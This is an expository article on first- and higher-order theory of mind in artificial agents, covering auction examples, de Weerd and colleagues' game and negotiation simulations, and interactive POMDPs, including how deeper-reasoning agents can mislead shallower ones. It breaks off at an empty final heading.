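# Second-order theory of mind in artificial agents and its role in exploitation and collusion

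## What does it mean to model what another agent knows?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to use these to predict what they do. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, traces research on it back to the question of whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Psychologists then asked when children start to do so, and the false-belief test became their standard method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and a child has to say where Maxi will look. A child who correctly points to the blue cupboard has predicted Maxi's action from a belief the child knows is false. In the original sample, none of the three- to four-year-olds did so, compared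 with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

The same idea applies to programs that bid, bargain or set prices against other agents. How much of it such a program needs in order to exploit an opponent or collude with a partner depends on how deep the attribution has to go. Researchers call that depth the order:

- A zero-order model is a model of what another agent does, and it attributes no beliefs to that agent.
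- A first-order model is a model of what another agent believes ("she thinks I will play rock").
- A second-order model is a model of what another agent believes about someone's beliefs ("she does not know that I know").

Orders of theory of mind have no natural upper limit. In *Logic and Social Cognition*, Verbrugge (2009) gives the general rule that reasoning of order *k* + 1 models reasoning of order *k*, in another agent or in oneself.

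A program that attributes a belief to another agent has to store extra information. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built simulated players of rock-paper-scissors and other games. Their zero-order player keeps one probability distribution, over the opponent's next move. Their first-order player keeps a second distribution, over the moves the opponent expects it to play, and predicts the opponent's move by working out what it would do in the opponent's place with those expectations.

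### An auction with one appraisal

Two bidders, A and B, want the same painting, which is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. It is worth 100 to either bidder if genuine and 20 if a copy, so a bidder who knows nothing more values it at 60. Both bidders can see every bid, and bidding ends at a fixed time. A has seen an appraisal that found the painting genuine, but B has not.

Suppose A bids 61 straight away. If B thinks A knows no more than he does, he learns nothing about the painting from the bid. He attributes it to taste or recklessness and won't bid above 60, so A pays 61 for something worth 100, a profit of 39. If B knows that A has seen an appraisal, he can infer the value from the same bid, because nobody who had read that the painting was a copy would offer more than 20. B now values the painting at 100 and keeps raising until A's profit is close to zero.

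A could also wait and bid 61 in the last seconds, when B has no time to answer. B has no reason to offer more than 60 before then. But late bids sometimes fail to arrive. If one in twenty does, waiting earns A an average of 39 × 0.95, or about 37, whatever B knows about her. So A should bid at once if B thinks she is uninformed (39 against 37) and wait if B knows she is informed (37 against roughly nothing).

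Now suppose A and B have met at twenty earlier sales, none of which involved an appraisal. At each one, B bid up to his own estimate and stopped. That history is the same whether or not B saw A leaving the appraiser's office this morning, so A can't work out from his past bids whether he saw her.

With a zero-order model, A reads the history, predicts that B will stop at 60 and bids at once, which is a costly mistake if he saw her. Modelling what B believes about the painting leads to the same mistake. He values it at 60, so A again predicts that he will stop there and misses that her own bid is about to change his mind. To choose correctly, she has to ask what B believes about what she knows. First-order modelling would help if B might have read the appraisal himself. His history would still point to 60, but if A had seen him reading it, she could predict that he would go to 100. A can thus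 predict B's bid from his past actions, from beliefs she attributes to him, or from beliefs she attributes to him about her own beliefs. Much of the disagreement over what artificial agents do is about which of these they are using.

Real auctions partly share this structure. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 480 auctions on eBay and Amazon. eBay auctions closed at a fixed time, while Amazon extended an auction whenever a bid came in during the last ten minutes. They argued that antiques dealers, whom other bidders recognise, have a reason to bid late on eBay, because an early bid from a known expert is a sign that the object is valuable. Late bids carry the risk in the example, since one service that placed them for its customers failed to deliver 4.5% of them in September 2000. Bidders bid late more often on eBay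 than on Amazon, and an earlier version of the paper (Roth and Ockenfels, 2000) reported more late bidding on eBay for antiques than for computers, whose prices anyone can look up.

This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Bidding late also works against rivals who raise their offers only after being outbid, and a bidder can do it for that reason without thinking about what anyone knows. A follow-up, *Some evidence on late bidding in eBay auctions*, provides stronger evidence. It finds that experts protecting private information are typically the last to bid, while collectors are often the first. But a dealer who has only noticed that her early bids attract other bidders would behave the same way as one who reasons about her reputation.

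The direction of the effect depends on the rules of the auction. *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) studies one bidder with private information against one with only public information. The informed bidder's profit rises when he gathers more information, and rises further when he does so openly rather than in secret. This is probably because a rival who cannot see the bids has nothing to learn from them, but can still worry that he will win only the paintings the expert did not want, and so bids low. A would therefore like B to know that she is informed when bids are sealed, but would rather he did not know in open bidding, at least if she means to bid early.

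### When a record of behaviour is enough

The three kinds of prediction can agree when everything B believes comes from the public record. Let *h* be that record, the history of actions and outcomes that every agent has seen, and let *b* be what B believes when he bids. His next bid depends on both, so write it as *f*(*h*, *b*). Under this condition, *b* is a function of *h*, say *g*(*h*), so his bid is *f*(*h*, *g*(*h*)), which depends on *h* alone. With enough data, an agent can learn this dependence directly without representing *b*.

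The argument fails when an agent has private information, meaning something it has observed and others have not. Two situations can then have the same *h* but different *b*, and a rule whose only input is *h* has to give the same prediction in both.

When an appraisal is published, A and B both value the painting at 100. Earlier sales with published appraisals show B bidding up to the appraised figure, so A makes the same forecast whether she extrapolates from those sales or reasons about what B believes. She also loses her advantage. Milgrom and Weber (1982) found in *A Theory of Auctions* that a seller can raise the expected price by adopting a policy of providing expert appraisals.

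Public information makes it possible for simple and deep models of an opponent to agree, but doesn't guarantee it. In rock-paper-scissors, both players see every past move, but the models can still make different predictions. If an opponent has mostly played paper, the zero-order player of de Weerd and colleagues expects her to play paper again. Their second-order player reasons that she will expect him to play scissors, so he predicts rock. A pattern-learner that tracked more than the frequency of her moves could also learn to predict this, though it might need many more rounds.

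Private information also makes actions informative to anyone who can guess the reasons for them. Verbrugge describes a public lecture at which three children, here called Ann, Bob and Carol, each held one of three cards. Ann had white, Bob blue and Carol red. When Ann asked Bob whether he had the red card, he knew who held each card before he answered. Ann would not have asked if she had held red herself, so she had white and Carol had red. Bob needed only a first-order model of Ann to infer this, but he had to assume that her question was sincere. Someone in the audience would have needed a second-order model to conclude, after Bob said no, that Bob knew that Carol did not know his card. Children of eight to ten often have great difficulty with such attributions in games.

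The auction argument needs two qualifications. First, A sees more than B's bids. If B is often in the corridor when A leaves the appraiser, and on those days he always chases her early bids, A can learn to wait before bidding when she sees him there, without any notion of what B knows. De Weerd and colleagues note that critics of research on animal minds raise the same objection: the animal may have learned from experience a behaviour that looks like mind-reading. A second-order model would help A most on the first such day, before she has anything to learn from.

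A correct prediction may also be worth little. Suppose B has seen A at the appraiser's half the time. If A cannot tell when this has happened, its best strategy is always to wait, which earns about 37 on average. If A can tell, it averages about 38, so reasoning about what B knows adds only about 1. If late bids fail one time in three instead of one in twenty, the figures are 26 and 32.5, and the gain is 6.5. Private information therefore makes it possible for A to gain from a second-order model, but the size of the gain depends on the stakes in each game.

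### Exploitation, collusion and common knowledge

Exploitation means using a particular opponent's predictability or false beliefs to earn more than safe play would, at that opponent's expense. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent, even a weak one. De Weerd and colleagues report that this random strategy earned only an average score in programming competitions. The program that won in 2000 detected regularities in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were modelling it in the same way.

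An agent can profit from a false belief without representing it. The A who reads only B's past bids and offers 61 at once does exactly this when B wrongly thinks her uninformed. (Most of the loss there falls on the seller, who gets 61 for a painting worth 100, so the auction fits the definition only loosely.)

Collusion is coordination between agents that ought to be competing, which raises their joint payoff at others' expense. Agents can collude without talking to each other. Roth and Ockenfels point out that if all the bidders on eBay hold back until the last seconds, some bids get lost and the winner pays less on average, which they call "a kind of implicit collusion against the seller". Each bidder has a reason to hold back as long as an early bid would start a bidding war. This is more a theoretical possibility than an observed one, since *Some evidence on late bidding in eBay auctions*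 reports no indication that late bidding could lead to collusive gains.

Discussions of coordination also distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, it is common knowledge. In the auction, if A and B have each read the appraisal in secret, they have mutual knowledge that the painting is genuine, but A may still think B doesn't know and bid accordingly. Publishing the appraisal would prevent that mistake.

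The difference can change what people do even when nobody is told a new fact about the world. In a puzzle from the same entry, two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both already knew, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have realized at the first ring that she herself was the messy one. Without the announcement, neither could reason this way, because neither could be sure the other knew that anyone was messy.

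### How different authors count

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, says that the field has used the term "theory of mind" without a rigorous definition, and the numbering of orders is inconsistent as a result. Two scales from outside psychology recur in work on artificial agents. The first applies to the interactive POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process with other agents in it), a planning model in which an agent keeps probabilities over the world and over other agents' types, including their beliefs. This scale, called depth of mentalising or DoM(*k*), counts the levels of nested opponent modelling, starting at −1 for an agent that models no other agents. The second, level-*k*, measures strategic depth. A level-*k* player best-responds to a level-(*k* − 1) player, and a level-0 player does not reason about others.

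| What the agent models | Depth of mentalising | Level-*k* | Matching test question | Beliefs in the chain, with the agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | DoM(−1) | Level 0 | none | none |
| What another does (zero-order) | DoM(0) | Level 1 | "Where is it?" | 1 |
| What another believes (first-order) | DoM(1) | Level 2 | "Where does Ben think it is?" | 2 |
| What another believes about beliefs (second-order) | DoM(2) | Level 3 | "Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is?" | 3 |

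Orders of theory of mind correspond only roughly to the levels in level-*k* theory. A zero-order agent and a level-1 player both attribute no reasoning to their opponent, but the zero-order agent learns the opponent's habits from past play, whereas level-*k* theory has to assume how a level-0 player behaves. A level-3 player expects an opponent of exactly level 2, while the second-order player of de Weerd and colleagues can also use its zero-order and first-order predictions. In theory-of-mind tests such as *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that has language models extract characters' beliefs from stories, order 0 means facts about the world. This is compatible with how the simulations use order 0 if an opponent's habits count as facts about the world.

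Readers are most likely to misread the last column. *ToMATO* (2025), another benchmark for language models, calls "B thinks that A thinks X" a second-order belief. Answering a question about that belief takes a second-order model, but B, who holds it, has only a first-order model of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes the holder in its count, so its "fourth-order" knowledge claim about a waiter and a guest describes a third-order model held by the guest. Players described as having second-order beliefs may therefore be what de Weerd and colleagues would call first-order agents. The sections below convert every count to the one used in the table's first column.

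Psychologists also distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. *EnactToM* describes Level 1 as knowing that someone can see a thing and Level 2 as knowing how it looks to them. These levels are unrelated to those in level-*k*. A question whose wording nests two beliefs may not require a second-order model to answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) proposes instead to count the distinct events that settle the question's successive layers, a number it calls the effective order.

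## How does an agent with second-order beliefs choose its moves, and what does it gain?

De Weerd and colleagues built rock-paper-scissors players simple enough to work through by hand, so a reader can see exactly what a second-order model can consist of. They wanted to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, the idea that reasoning about other minds evolved because it helps individuals outwit their rivals. They set agents with different orders of theory of mind against each other in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and later in a bargaining game where each side has information to hide.

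### Three tables and two confidences

As in the paper, the agent is "he" here and his opponent "she", though both are programs. A second-order agent adds a third table to the two that a first-order agent keeps. Each table spreads a total probability of 1 over rock, paper and scissors:

- b(0) is his forecast of her next move.
- b(1) is the forecast of his next move that he attributes to her.
- b(2) is the forecast of her next move that, in his view, she attributes to him.

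A zero-order agent uses b(0) to choose the move with the highest expected score, where a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the paper's example, b(0) gives the opponent a probability of 0.5 of playing rock, 0.3 of playing paper and 0.2 of playing scissors. The agent plays paper, because its expected score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with −0.1 for rock and −0.2 for scissors. In a game with several stages, the agent also adds the best value it expects to reach after each move.

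To use b(1), the agent calculates his opponent's best move in the same way, using her payoffs and treating b(1) as her own b(0). In the example, b(1) gives rock 0.4, paper 0.5 and scissors 0.1, so her best move is paper. His prediction is a single move, so he can easily check it against what she plays.

To make a second-order prediction, the agent imagines how his opponent would predict his own move. He works out what he would play if b(2) were his forecast, because a first-order opponent would expect that move from him. Since he doesn't assume that she fully trusts this expectation, he gives it a weight of 0.8, gives b(1) the remaining 0.2, and works out her best reply to the mixture. The researchers fixed the 0.8 in advance, and the agent never revises it in response to her play. They report that results looked the same for any value above 0.5.

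The agent now has a table and two predictions, which may disagree. Two confidences, c1 and c2, each between 0 and 1, determine how much weight the predictions get:

```
prediction 1 = her best reply to b(1)
prediction 2 = her best reply to 0.2 × b(1) + 0.8 × (his best reply to b(2))
forecast     = (1 − c2) × [(1 − c1) × b(0) + c1 × prediction 1] + c2 × prediction 2
```

The agent then plays the best reply to the forecast. Suppose a first-order agent has the tables above and c1 is 0.9. Mixing b(0) with the prediction of paper gives probabilities of 0.05 for rock, 0.93 for paper and 0.02 for scissors, so the agent plays scissors. A zero-order agent with the same b(0) would play paper.

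After both players move, he updates everything at a single learning speed, λ, between 0 and 1. In each table, he multiplies the old values by 1 − λ and adds λ to the value of the latest move, using her move in b(0) and b(2) and his own in b(1). He never learns if λ = 0 and remembers only the last round if λ = 1. He assumes she learns at the same speed as he does, so the beliefs he attributes to her are usually somewhat wrong.

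The confidences follow a similar rule. If the first-order prediction was right, c1 rises to (1 − λ)c1 + λ, and if it was wrong, c1 falls to (1 − λ)c1. A wrong second-order prediction lowers c2 in the same way, but a correct one raises c2 only if the first-order prediction was wrong, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. In the paper's example, λ is 0.6, c1 is 0.9, c2 is 0.1, both orders predict paper, and she plays paper, so c1 rises to 0.96 and c2 remains at 0.1.

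This restriction makes the agent slow to assume that his opponent reasons more deeply than her moves require. It applies only from c2 upwards; c1 rises even when b(0) pointed to the same move. Both c1 and c2 start at zero, so every agent at first plays like a zero-order agent. An agent in an interactive POMDP also infers an opponent's depth from her behaviour, but it keeps probabilities over many beliefs she might hold, while the agent described here keeps a single guess.

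### After rock against rock

Suppose both players have just played rock and λ = 1. All three tables now give rock a probability of 1, and each confidence is either 0 or 1.

- Order zero: he expects her to play rock again, so he plays paper.
- Order one, with c1 at 1: he thinks she expects rock from him and will play paper, so he plays scissors.
- Order two, with c2 at 1: he thinks she thinks he expects rock from her, and that she therefore expects paper from him. From her seat, against 0.8 paper and 0.2 rock, scissors is worth 0.6, paper 0.2 and rock −0.8. He predicts scissors, so he plays rock.

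A second-order agent can make any of these choices, depending on which of its predictions have recently come true. If both confidences are zero, it plays paper.

We can see how the confidences work by continuing the game under the same rules. Suppose a second-order agent plays a first-order opponent that also learns at λ = 1, and all confidences are zero after the rock-rock round.

| Round | Order he relies on | He plays | Order she relies on | She plays | Result |
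|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | paper | 0 | paper | tie |
| 2 | 1 | rock | 1 | rock | tie |
| 3 | 2 | rock | 0 | paper | she wins |
| 4 | 1 | scissors | 0 | paper | he wins |
| 5 | 1 | paper | 1 | rock | he wins |
| 6 | 1 | rock | 0 | scissors | he wins |

In round 1, each player's first-order prediction comes true, so both rely on first-order predictions in round 2. These fail, but his second-order prediction of rock succeeds, so c2 rises to 1. In round 3 he makes the second-order inference described above and loses, because her first-order prediction also failed in round 2 and she has gone back to zero-order play. He doesn't anticipate this because he models her with a fixed confidence of 0.8.

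Two first-order agents in the same position would mirror each other and tie every round. The second-order agent loses round 3 when he switches to second-order play, but this breaks the symmetry, and he wins every later round using first-order predictions. In round 5, for example, both of his predictions are right, so c2 stays at zero. From some other starting positions, he wins rounds directly through second-order predictions. A second-order agent's profit therefore doesn't always come from second-order reasoning, even when its design makes clear what it can represent.

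### Where the second-order belief comes from

Both b(0) and b(2) move towards the opponent's moves at the same rate, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ each round. In the paper's example, b(0) assigns rock a probability of 0.5 and b(2) assigns it 0.3. After one round with λ = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.12. With λ = 0.1, about 12% of the original gap remains after 20 games, and with λ = 1 it disappears after one. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this convergence to symmetric information. Both players see every move, so the agent comes to believe that a first-order opponent knows his zero-order beliefs.

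After enough rounds, the second-order agent's estimate of what his opponent thinks he believes is the same running average of her past moves as b(0). Apart from the random starting values in his tables, he has no information that a zero-order agent lacks. He does more calculation on the same record. In the notation of the auction example, his opponent's belief *b* is a function *g*(*h*) of the public record, which he computes.

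At λ = 1 the calculation reduces to three rules. An order-zero agent plays whatever beats its opponent's last move, an order-one agent plays whatever its own last move would have beaten, and an order-two agent copies its opponent's last move. A program could store these rules, track which rules' predictions had come true, and make the same moves without any table representing a belief. An agent with nested models still does not need the rounds a pattern-learner would take to discover the rules, but success in such a game cannot show that an agent needs to represent what its opponent believes.

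### Four games without secrets

The researchers tested the agents in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and three other zero-sum games. Elemental rock-paper-scissors has five moves, each of which loses to one other. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five, but each loses to two others, so every move has two best replies. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round. The higher token wins the round, and nobody can use a token twice, so playing the 5 early leaves a player weaker later. Random play averages zero in all four games.

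In the rock-paper-scissors family, a trial was 20 games against the same opponent, and each reported score is an average over 500 trials. For Limited Bidding, which takes longer to learn, a trial was 50 games. The researchers varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. They mostly report matches against an opponent one order lower, and say that larger gaps led to similar scores.

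| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Elemental version | Lizard-Spock version | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 against 0 | Wins on average if its λ is above 0.1 | Wins by slightly less | Usually wins, but does badly against λ = 1 | Wins on average if its λ is above 0.08 |
| Order 2 against 1 | Wins by slightly less than order 1 does | Wins | Wins if its λ is above 0.7, loses if it learns slowly | Wins on average if its λ is above 0.12 |
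| Order 3 against 2 | Small advantage | Small advantage | Does well only against slow learners | Barely ahead |
| Order 4 against 3 | Wins only if it learns faster | Wins only if it learns faster | Faster learner usually wins, with a tiny edge for order 4 at similar speeds | No advantage |

First- and second-order theory of mind both clearly help an agent. In rock-paper-scissors, the first-order agent wins almost every round against a zero-order opponent when both learn quickly. A fast-learning opponent is easy to predict because it bases each move on the last round alone. A slow-learning opponent is harder to predict because it ends up nearly indifferent between its options, so a small error in the agent's model of its beliefs leads to a wrong prediction. In Limited Bidding, the second-order agent's margin over a first-order opponent is on average 0.13 smaller than the first-order agent's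 margin over a zero-order opponent, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Third-order theory of mind adds less than second-order. In Limited Bidding, a third-order agent averages more than 0.1 against a second-order opponent only when the opponent doesn't learn at all. In rock-paper-scissors, the gain may be small because the game has only three moves and so allows only three different predictions. The elemental version tests this explanation, because it has five moves but still a single best reply to each. The third-order agent does better in this version against opponents that never learn, but its advantage over a second-order agent remains small.

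De Weerd and colleagues trace the problem to the way a second-order opponent keeps changing the order at which she plays. She and the third-order agent both begin at order zero, find that first-order predictions are correct, and move up to first-order play. Second-order predictions then start to succeed, so both move up again. But the opponent has no model of a second-order player, so all her predictions now fail and she moves back towards order zero. The third-order agent responds by playing at order one, which she can recognise, and she moves up again. He could predict her if she stayed at order two, but she doesn't stay there.

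These results come from games between similar agents. Each opponent had the same architecture with one table fewer, so the deeper agent's model always described it fairly well. Each opponent also chose the move with the highest expected value, which made it predictable. The deeper agent relies heavily on this predictability, as the lizard-Spock game shows. In that game, an opponent with λ = 1 often has two equally good replies and picks one at random, so a first-order agent that expects a particular one is wrong half the time. The researchers suggest that a simpler agent could protect itself by choosing moves with probabilities proportional to their expected payoffs.

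They also say it would be interesting to test their agents directly against more classical strategies and heuristics. Additional experiments, which they mention briefly, suggest that in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent gains more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from representing her mental states, while in Limited Bidding, theory of mind brings benefits that such memory does not. This fits the argument about public records, since a ready-made way of generating predictions is more valuable when there are more situations to learn about.

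### Bargaining with a hidden goal

In all these games, the only thing an agent can't observe about his opponent is how she thinks. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) studies what happens when she also has private information. It uses Colored Trails, a board game that other researchers designed for studying negotiation. Two players, each with four coloured chips, start in the middle of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. Each player has a goal tile at least three steps away and doesn't know where the other's goal is.

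A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, the players take turns proposing a new division of the chips. A player who receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or withdraw, and both players lose one point for every round of bargaining. Both can gain from a trade if they need different colours, but they also compete for the spare chips.

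The zero-order agent learns which offers succeed. It groups offers by how many chips go each way and ignores the colours, so if partners accepted 220 of 250 offers of two chips for one, it starts the next game with an estimated 88% chance that any such offer will be accepted. It then lowers its estimates as the partner rejects offers and makes her own. The agent models its partner's behaviour without attributing any goal to her.

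A first-order agent also keeps a probability for each tile that might be his partner's goal. When she makes an offer, he rules out every tile for which that offer would leave her no better off than no deal. Among the rest, he favours tiles for which her offer is close to the best one he would have made in her place. If she asks for his black chip, for instance, her goal is probably a tile that the chip would help her reach.

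A second-order agent realises that she may be reading his offers in the same way. In the paper's example, one offer would let her exclude five tiles as his goal, while another would let her exclude only two. He can choose an informative offer so that she responds with one that is useful to both of them. He can also mislead her by exaggerating the value of the chips he already holds and playing down the value of those he wants. He chooses whichever approach he expects to earn him more.

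The researchers let each pair of agents practise for 200 games, then averaged their gains over ten runs of 1,000 games. Two zero-order agents could do surprisingly well. When both had a learning speed (λ) of about 0.2, they gained over 400 points between them, after an average of 4.4 turns. But each could get a larger share by learning more slowly, because it would stick to its demands until the other gave way. If both have λ = 0, negotiations fail. The researchers compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

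Replacing one of the pair with a first-order agent prevents the breakdown. The first-order agent recognises that a modest deal is better than none and makes the concessions needed to reach one, while its stubborn partner doesn't model it at all. Unlike in the zero-sum games, both agents gain from the first-order modelling, but the zero-order partner gets the larger share.

Second-order agents did much better against partners who model others. Paired with a first-order agent, they usually took the larger share, regardless of who made the first offer or how fast each agent learned. Two second-order agents split the gains fairly evenly, and the learning speed that earned each the most also produced the largest total. Against a zero-order partner, second-order beliefs gave no advantage over first-order ones, presumably because such a partner doesn't infer the agent's goal from its offers, so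 the agent can't influence that inference.

Second-order beliefs gave agents a better share and a more stable agreement, but the best joint result for two second-order agents was lower than the best for two zero-order agents. This is partly because second-order agents take longer. They often open with an offer they expect the partner to refuse, to draw out a counteroffer they want.

The goals in this game are private, but the offers are public. Her belief about his goal depends on offers he made himself, so he can reconstruct it approximately from the record, even if he doesn't know exactly how fast she learns or what she assumed at the start. He therefore avoids the problem in the auction example, where A cannot tell whether B saw her leaving the appraiser's. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, her belief about him can be false while he knows the truth, and he can profit from keeping it false.

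The researchers also had 27 students bargain with the agents. Each student played 24 games, eight each against the zero-order, first-order and second-order agents, with at most six offers per game. The students knew they would face different computer agents but weren't told that the agents reasoned at different depths. On average, they scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 fewer than the first-order agent. Their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's, and games against that agent tended to produce the least wasteful deals.

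When a third-order agent scored the students' play, their offers also looked more like a second-order agent's when they were facing one. They adjusted within a few games, whereas earlier experiments had usually found people slow to do so. People can therefore respond to a partner that reasons at a higher order, but the experiment doesn't show how often this matters, since the researchers picked the 24 games partly because simulations predicted different outcomes for partners of different orders.

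### Open goals on unfamiliar boards

A later version of the game gave almost the opposite result for first-order modelling. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes simulations in which two rivals simultaneously make one offer each to a third player, the responder. She accepts whichever offer is better for her, or neither. Everyone can see the board, the chips and all three goals.

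A rival bids differently with each added order of theory of mind. In the paper's example, a zero-order agent finds two offers equally attractive because both would raise his own score by 70 points. He doesn't consider that one would lower the responder's score by 10 points and the other would raise it by 55. A first-order rival considers the two offers equally likely. If the rival also offered her 55 points and kept 75, he would win three times out of four, for an expected gain of 56.25. He does better by offering her 60, which is certain to win and gains him 70.

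A second-order agent expects that offer of 60. He would have to give up a chip he needs to beat it, which would reduce his own gain to 5, so he matches it instead. He gains 65 if the responder picks him, and she is equally likely to pick either, so his expected gain is 32.5.

The researchers gave the agents 1,000 games of practice, scored one more game, and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. They varied how much changed from one game to the next. The table shows an agent's average gain against a zero-order rival.

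| Environment | Order-zero agent | Order-one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals every time | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals every time | 0 | 22.0 |

When only the goals changed and the board and chips stayed the same, the zero-order agent still made a small gain. In all three environments, second-order and third-order agents gained further, smaller advantages against rivals that modelled others, but fourth-order agents gained no additional advantage.

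De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most useful in unpredictable environments. They suggest this is also why it tends to help more in competition than in cooperation, since competitors have a reason to be unpredictable while partners try to be easy to read. They attribute the contrast with their earlier bargaining study at least partly to that study's alternating offers, which give a zero-order agent several chances to learn on the same board.

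The gap between 22 and 0 overstates the benefit of modelling other minds. The zero-order agent in these simulations looks up how often the responder accepted an offer on exactly the same board. There are 5²⁵ possible boards, so it practically never sees one twice. It therefore keeps its initial belief that the responder will accept anything, asks for all the responder's chips and gets none. The zero-order agent of the earlier study also met a new board in every game, but it grouped offers by the number of chips and often struck good bargains. A learner that generalises in a similar way, without attributing beliefs to anyone, would probably close part of the gap.

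The first-order agent gains by applying the other players' visible goals to a board he has never seen, not by knowing that others believe something different from what he believes. Only the players' reasoning is private, and both rivals see the responder's answer to every offer, so the first-order agent's b(0) and b(1) are identical, as the researchers point out.

When both rivals reason more deeply, the responder benefits most. On an unchanging board, two zero-order rivals gained an average of 15.0 points each, and the responder gained 21.4. Two second-order rivals gained 14.4 each, and the responder gained 28.1. Each rival had a reason to anticipate the other's offer, but doing so led both to concede more of their gains to the responder, the opposite of what colluding rivals would do.

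## How does an agent that models beliefs deceive one that does not?

De Weerd and colleagues' bargaining agents could mislead a partner by exaggerating the value of the chips they already held. Explaining this deception step by step requires a model in which an agent can be unsure what another believes and can predict how its own actions will change that belief. The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, allows for both.

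### Beliefs about the world and about other agents

An ordinary POMDP describes one agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The agent has a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state of the world, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. It treats other agents only as noise in how the world changes, so it never learns anything about them.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replace the state of the world with an interactive state, which pairs a state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple one without beliefs, such as the assumption that the other agent picks every action equally often. It can also be a type, which contains the other agent's belief and everything else that determines its rational choice, including its possible actions, what it can observe and its rewards. The other agent's belief is also a distribution over interactive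 states, so it can cover the first agent's beliefs, and so on.

They also assume that no agent can see or directly alter another's model. An agent can influence that model only by changing the world in ways the other will observe. A deceiver therefore has to choose its actions based on the conclusions its victim will draw from them.

After each round, the agent revises its belief as follows:

```
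new probability of (new state, new type) is proportional to the sum,
over old states, old types and the other agent's possible actions, of

    old probability of (old state, old type)
  × probability that an agent of the old type takes that action
  × probability that both agents' actions lead to the new state
  × probability of what the agent itself observed
  × probability that the other agent observed something that
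    would turn its old type into the new one
```

The agent must solve the other agent's decision problem to compute the second factor, and must carry out the other agent's belief update as part of its own update to compute the last factor.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose the agent knows that the other player starts with no idea where the tiger is. Such a player will listen, and will then be 85% sure of one side or the other. The agent also listens and hears a growl on the left. Its new belief covers the tiger and the other player together:

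| | Other player thinks the tiger is on the left | Other player thinks it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger is on the left | 72.25% | 12.75% |
| Tiger is on the right | 2.25% | 12.75% |

The agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and 74.5% sure that the other player thinks so too. The other player's belief matters because the tiger may move whenever anyone opens a door. In a version where the agent began with no idea what the other player believed, it could later predict with about 97% confidence that she would listen, while an agent that treats her as noise remained at 80% confidence. Both agents did equally well with one move left, and tracking beliefs began to help only with three.

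Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put this agent at level 1, which corresponds to DoM(0) on the depth-of-mentalising scale. DoM(0) usually means a zero-order model, but this agent has a first-order model because it represents what the other player believes about the tiger. The mismatch arises because even the simplest player in the tiger game has a belief to attribute.

### Why an agent can't represent one deeper than itself

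Infinitely nested beliefs are not computable, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build their agents from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. If an agent considers *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) presents a way to track nested beliefs with less computation by sampling them at each level, but sampling does not reduce the number of possible plans.

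An agent built this way only assigns probabilities to opponents that reason less deeply than it does. Bayes' rule moves probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, so the probability of any other opponent stays at zero whatever that opponent does. The agent settles on the shallower model that best fits the opponent's behavior, even if the fit is poor, and may become very confident in it.

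Adding a level of modelling solves the problem for one opponent, but the agent can still be deceived by an opponent that models one level deeper. No agent can avoid this entirely, because to represent every possible opponent correctly it would have to represent those that model it, and therefore itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

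They conclude only that a finite agent could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, go further and describe shallow agents as "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones. That claim doesn't follow from the impossibility result, because a wrong model can still predict well enough, and a deeper agent may not be able to profit from the errors. In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, for example, third-order agents gained little against second-order opponents that had no correct model of them.

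### Posing as a random sender

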